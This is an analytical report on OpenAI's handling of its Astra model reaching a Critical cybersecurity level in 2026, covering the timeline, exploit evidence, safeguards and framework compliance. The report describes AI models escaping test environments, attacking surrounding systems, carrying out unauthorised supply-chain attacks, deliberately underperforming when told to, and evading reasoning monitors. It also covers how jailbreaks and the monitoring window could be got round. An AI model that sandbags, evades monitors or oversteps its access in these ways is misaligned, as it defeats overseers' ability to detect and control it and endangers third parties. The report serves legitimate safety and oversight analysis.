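In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. This was the first public test of a top-level cyber trigger. OpenAI released the model four weeks later.

### From the first alarm to release

After a few days of internal tests and expert assessment, OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could no longer rule out that Astra met the definition of Critical, though it could not yet show this. It announced its conclusion the next day, and on 1 September it said it now believed Astra had reached the level.

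OpenAI released the model on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for vetted defenders, got it first. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would get it "in the coming days".

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Time from 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| February | First treated a model as High in cybersecurity | About six months before |
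| After the Hugging Face break-in in July | Paused some training for two weeks | Began before, as far as the record shows |
| 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out Critical | 0 days |
| 7 August | Announced this and paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules | 1 day after |
| 18 August | Said it would revise its framework; its largest planned training run was still on hold | 12 days after |
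| 28 August | Restarted that run | 22 days after |
| 1 September | Said that Astra met the Critical threshold | 26 days after |
| 3 September | Released Astra | 28 days after |

If the High level is treated as an early warning of Critical, it gave OpenAI about six months' notice. The length of task that the best models can handle roughly triples in that time, at the pace METR measured in November. The Critical finding came only four weeks before release, and OpenAI confirmed it two days before release.

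### The evidence OpenAI published

Part of the evidence came from automated tests. On ExploitBench, a model has to write exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages. The model gets a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and it earns full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried.

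Because Astra may have remembered some of these flaws from training, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ends. Astra took control of the software much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. It also found two zero-days during these tests and used them in its exploits. These results are better evidence than the perfect score because Astra could not have remembered the flaws from training.

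The most direct evidence came from tests on two real products, a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. Experts monitored the tests for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI did not let them suggest ideas or steer the work.

In the browser test, Astra built a working chain of exploits in 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy of the browser it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. OpenAI asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, and Astra did so in another 12 hours. The finished attack could run commands on a computer once the browser opened a prepared file. In the other test, Astra went from an ordinary user account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

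OpenAI's two accounts of the operating system test differ slightly. On 1 September OpenAI wrote that Astra had combined several flaws, but in the system card two days later it wrote that Astra had used one. This hardly affects the case for Critical, since Astra gained full control either way. A bigger limitation is that OpenAI gave no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably Astra could repeat its successes.

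Irregular also tested Astra on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226, or 38%, compared with 34, or 15%, for Sol. Astra found zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One let a person without a login read and change any data in a widely used database system. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

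### Which condition Astra met

OpenAI did not say which of the two Critical conditions Astra had met, the one about zero-day exploits or the one about whole attacks. But its explanation closely follows the exploit condition. OpenAI described Astra as able to turn unknown flaws into working exploits for a wide range of well-defended software "without a person guiding each step".

The published evidence fits that explanation. The browser and operating system tests ended when Astra had a working exploit, so it did not have to choose an organisation to attack, move through its network, avoid its security team or steal something.

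OpenAI reported results from its own cyber range for some earlier models, including GPT-5.3-Codex, but Astra's system card includes none. The nearest substitute is Irregular's set of ten multi-stage scenarios. Astra solved nine at least once, compared with six for Sol. This is fairly strong evidence of end-to-end autonomy, but it does not clearly show that Astra meets the whole-attack condition, because Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets.

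Completing a cyber range would not necessarily have led to a Critical rating, since GPT-5.5 sometimes completed AISI's undefended company network and OpenAI rated it only High. Astra's success on AISI's hardest range is stronger evidence, but AISI published that result after OpenAI had made its decision.

In practice, OpenAI's top threshold, Critical, worked as a component trigger, because finding and exploiting flaws was enough to reach it. People who feared that a model would not reach Critical until it could carry out a whole attack alone were wrong about this case.

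The trigger still required autonomy within that skill. OpenAI notes that people usually work closely with AI in this kind of research, pointing it towards promising code and steering it away from dead ends. OpenAI deliberately excluded such help from the test. A model that needed an hour of expert advice to build the same exploits would have failed, although it might be just as useful to an intelligence agency.

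OpenAI could estimate how much the ban on human help delayed the trigger by repeating the two tests with Sol and letting experts give a fixed number of hints. If Sol succeeded with three hints, then experts working with a model could already do much of what the tests require in July. If it still failed with 30, the ban probably made little difference.

The result also depended on a generous reading of the definition's phrase "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI's experts described one browser and one operating system. Irregular's tests add more products, but none of the ones Astra broke into was fully hardened by Irregular's standard. If OpenAI had adopted that standard and insisted on ten separate products, the trigger might not have fired in September. The loose wording let OpenAI act earlier, but another developer could use it to delay acting.

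### What OpenAI had said it would do

OpenAI's rule was to halt development at Critical until it had specified sufficient safeguards. It also wrote in the April 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August, OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security rules. Eleven days later, some training and testing of Astra met the rules and was going ahead, while OpenAI kept "a significant number" of other jobs on hold. It moved safety and alignment research to more secure systems first.

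On a strict reading, this broke the rule, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes as a commitment to pause development. On 7 August, OpenAI had only begun to put its stricter controls in place and had published no standard for judging whether they were sufficient.

OpenAI has two possible defences. The first is that in August it had only failed to rule out Critical, and by the time it said Astra met the threshold, it also believed its safeguards were sufficient. The second is that it had in effect specified the safeguards by listing them on 7 August, so any work that complied with them could continue.

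The first defence is weak because OpenAI had applied its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex when it had the same kind of doubt. A developer that waits for certainty before halting would also lose most of the benefit of halting. The second defence is better because, if the rule is meant to prevent unsafe development, stopping only the unsafe work achieves that with less disruption. But OpenAI would then have to judge correctly which work is safe, which a complete halt would not require.

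### How much of the slowdown the trigger caused

The Hugging Face break-in caused some of the delay. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then decided job by job what could resume. OpenAI also attributes the two-week pause in training to the incident, although the pause covered some training for Astra.

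The slowdown was under way before OpenAI announced its finding. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that week that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

After the Critical finding, OpenAI expanded its monitoring requirement for Astra. It had previously required monitoring only during training and tests, but from 7 August it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. A White House official also told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration of its plans to delay the release. Axios could not establish when OpenAI had meant to release Astra, so the length of the delay is unclear.

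OpenAI held back the largest training run, which was for future versions of Astra, until it had set stricter requirements for the run's security and for evidence that the model was behaving as intended. It restarted the run on 28 August, but some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Both the finding and the break-in probably contributed to these delays, but OpenAI does not separate their effects in its accounts.

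### The safeguards

OpenAI designed the safeguards in case people misused Astra or Astra did something harmful that nobody had asked for. During development, OpenAI encrypted saved copies of the model and restricted access to them, isolated test systems from the internet, and monitored Astra's reasoning and actions. It also began requiring models like Astra to pass an alignment test before staff could use them, and at first gave access to only a limited group.

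The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it checks. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the work unless they establish within the next 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

An hour is short compared with the 12 hours Astra had to find and exploit flaws in an operating system, so staff might catch it while it was still building an exploit. But a model with a finished exploit could do damage in much less than an hour, and the hour starts only when the monitors detect something.

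For customers, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more kinds of harmful request and added further checks on its output. In tests with prompts designed to get round refusals, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. At Astra's rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would get past the refusals at least once about 59% of the time. OpenAI therefore still depends on the other checks and on restricting suspicious accounts.

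In outside testing, four private companies looked for ways around the complete set of safeguards and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious weakness. OpenAI itself found new ways to get help with exploits, and says it has added protections against them.

Astra completed 2.4% of requests for an exploit to demonstrate a flaw with standard access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue, the version for vetted defenders. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Defenders without vetted access therefore miss out on a lot of useful help, and an attacker who took over a vetted account would gain a great deal.

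The weakest part may be the monitoring of Astra's own behaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol because it has more control over what its written reasoning reveals and can sometimes evade monitors when told to. AISI also examined this before release but ran out of time to complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, which is one of the clearer signs that four weeks was a tight schedule.

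Evidence on how Astra behaves is mixed. OpenAI set traps, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, that gave models a chance to attack the systems around a test instead of solving it. Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But on 28 September AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models in its simulations. OpenAI may have fixed the behaviour it had already seen without fixing related behaviour in other settings.

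Poor monitoring could also delay the next trigger. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that secretly underperformed. There is no sign that Astra did this in its cyber tests, and its high scores make it unlikely. But a future model that did could pass a threshold without its test results showing it.

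### The revised framework

OpenAI said on 18 August that it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* adds that outside organisations would take part. When OpenAI designated Astra Critical two weeks later, it still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework.

Two later OpenAI documents partly overlap with the Preparedness Framework but do not replace it. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, gives early guidelines for the written safety arguments that OpenAI thinks developers should produce before they continue a major training run. At the time, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes OpenAI's safeguards from research through to release. OpenAI does not appear to have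 published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December.

The delay matters because OpenAI set the standard for Critical safeguards at the same time as it decided that Astra's safeguards met it. Under the framework, an internal group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides. If OpenAI had published the standard in July, outsiders could have compared the September safeguards with it. For the next Critical model, they can at least compare its safeguards with Astra's.

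It is also unclear who was responsible for the framework that summer. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites an August report in the Financial Times that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### Whether the alarm came in time

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, asked whether OpenAI had caught the danger in time. It caught the danger of misuse by customers in time, because outsiders could not use Astra until 28 days after the first alarm, and OpenAI had stronger protections in place by then. The trigger also led OpenAI to hold back its best model despite strong commercial reasons to release it.

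Four weeks was probably enough only because OpenAI already had most of what it needed. It had been improving its High safeguards since February, and the July break-in had forced it to start securing its research systems.

The Critical threshold was triggered too late to give any lead time against harm during development. Astra already had the dangerous skills when OpenAI tested it, and it is unclear for how long. If someone had stolen the model in July, or if Astra had attacked another company during a test, the Critical safeguards would not yet have been in place. This was a realistic concern because, according to Constantin, OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what that model could do.

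Security professionals disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) found that most welcomed the pause. John Strand, who owns a security company, objected that AI companies had spent more than a year warning everyone else about the need for safeguards without putting them in place themselves, and he called for outside oversight. The July break-in supports his criticism, though the August decision shows that a company's own rules can have some effect.

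Restricting Astra can give defenders a head start until open-weight models catch up, provided that the safeguards hold and nobody steals the model. Epoch AI estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on hacking, which suggests that one as capable as Astra would appear around March or April 2027. Nick Mo, who runs another security company, argued that the restrictions would achieve little because open-weight models already had similar abilities, but this looks overstated given Epoch's estimate.

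OpenAI could have gained lead time during development without lowering the threshold. Its framework already requires extra safeguards for models that it forecasts will reach Critical. If it had made that forecast for Astra in July, those safeguards would have been required before the August tests began.
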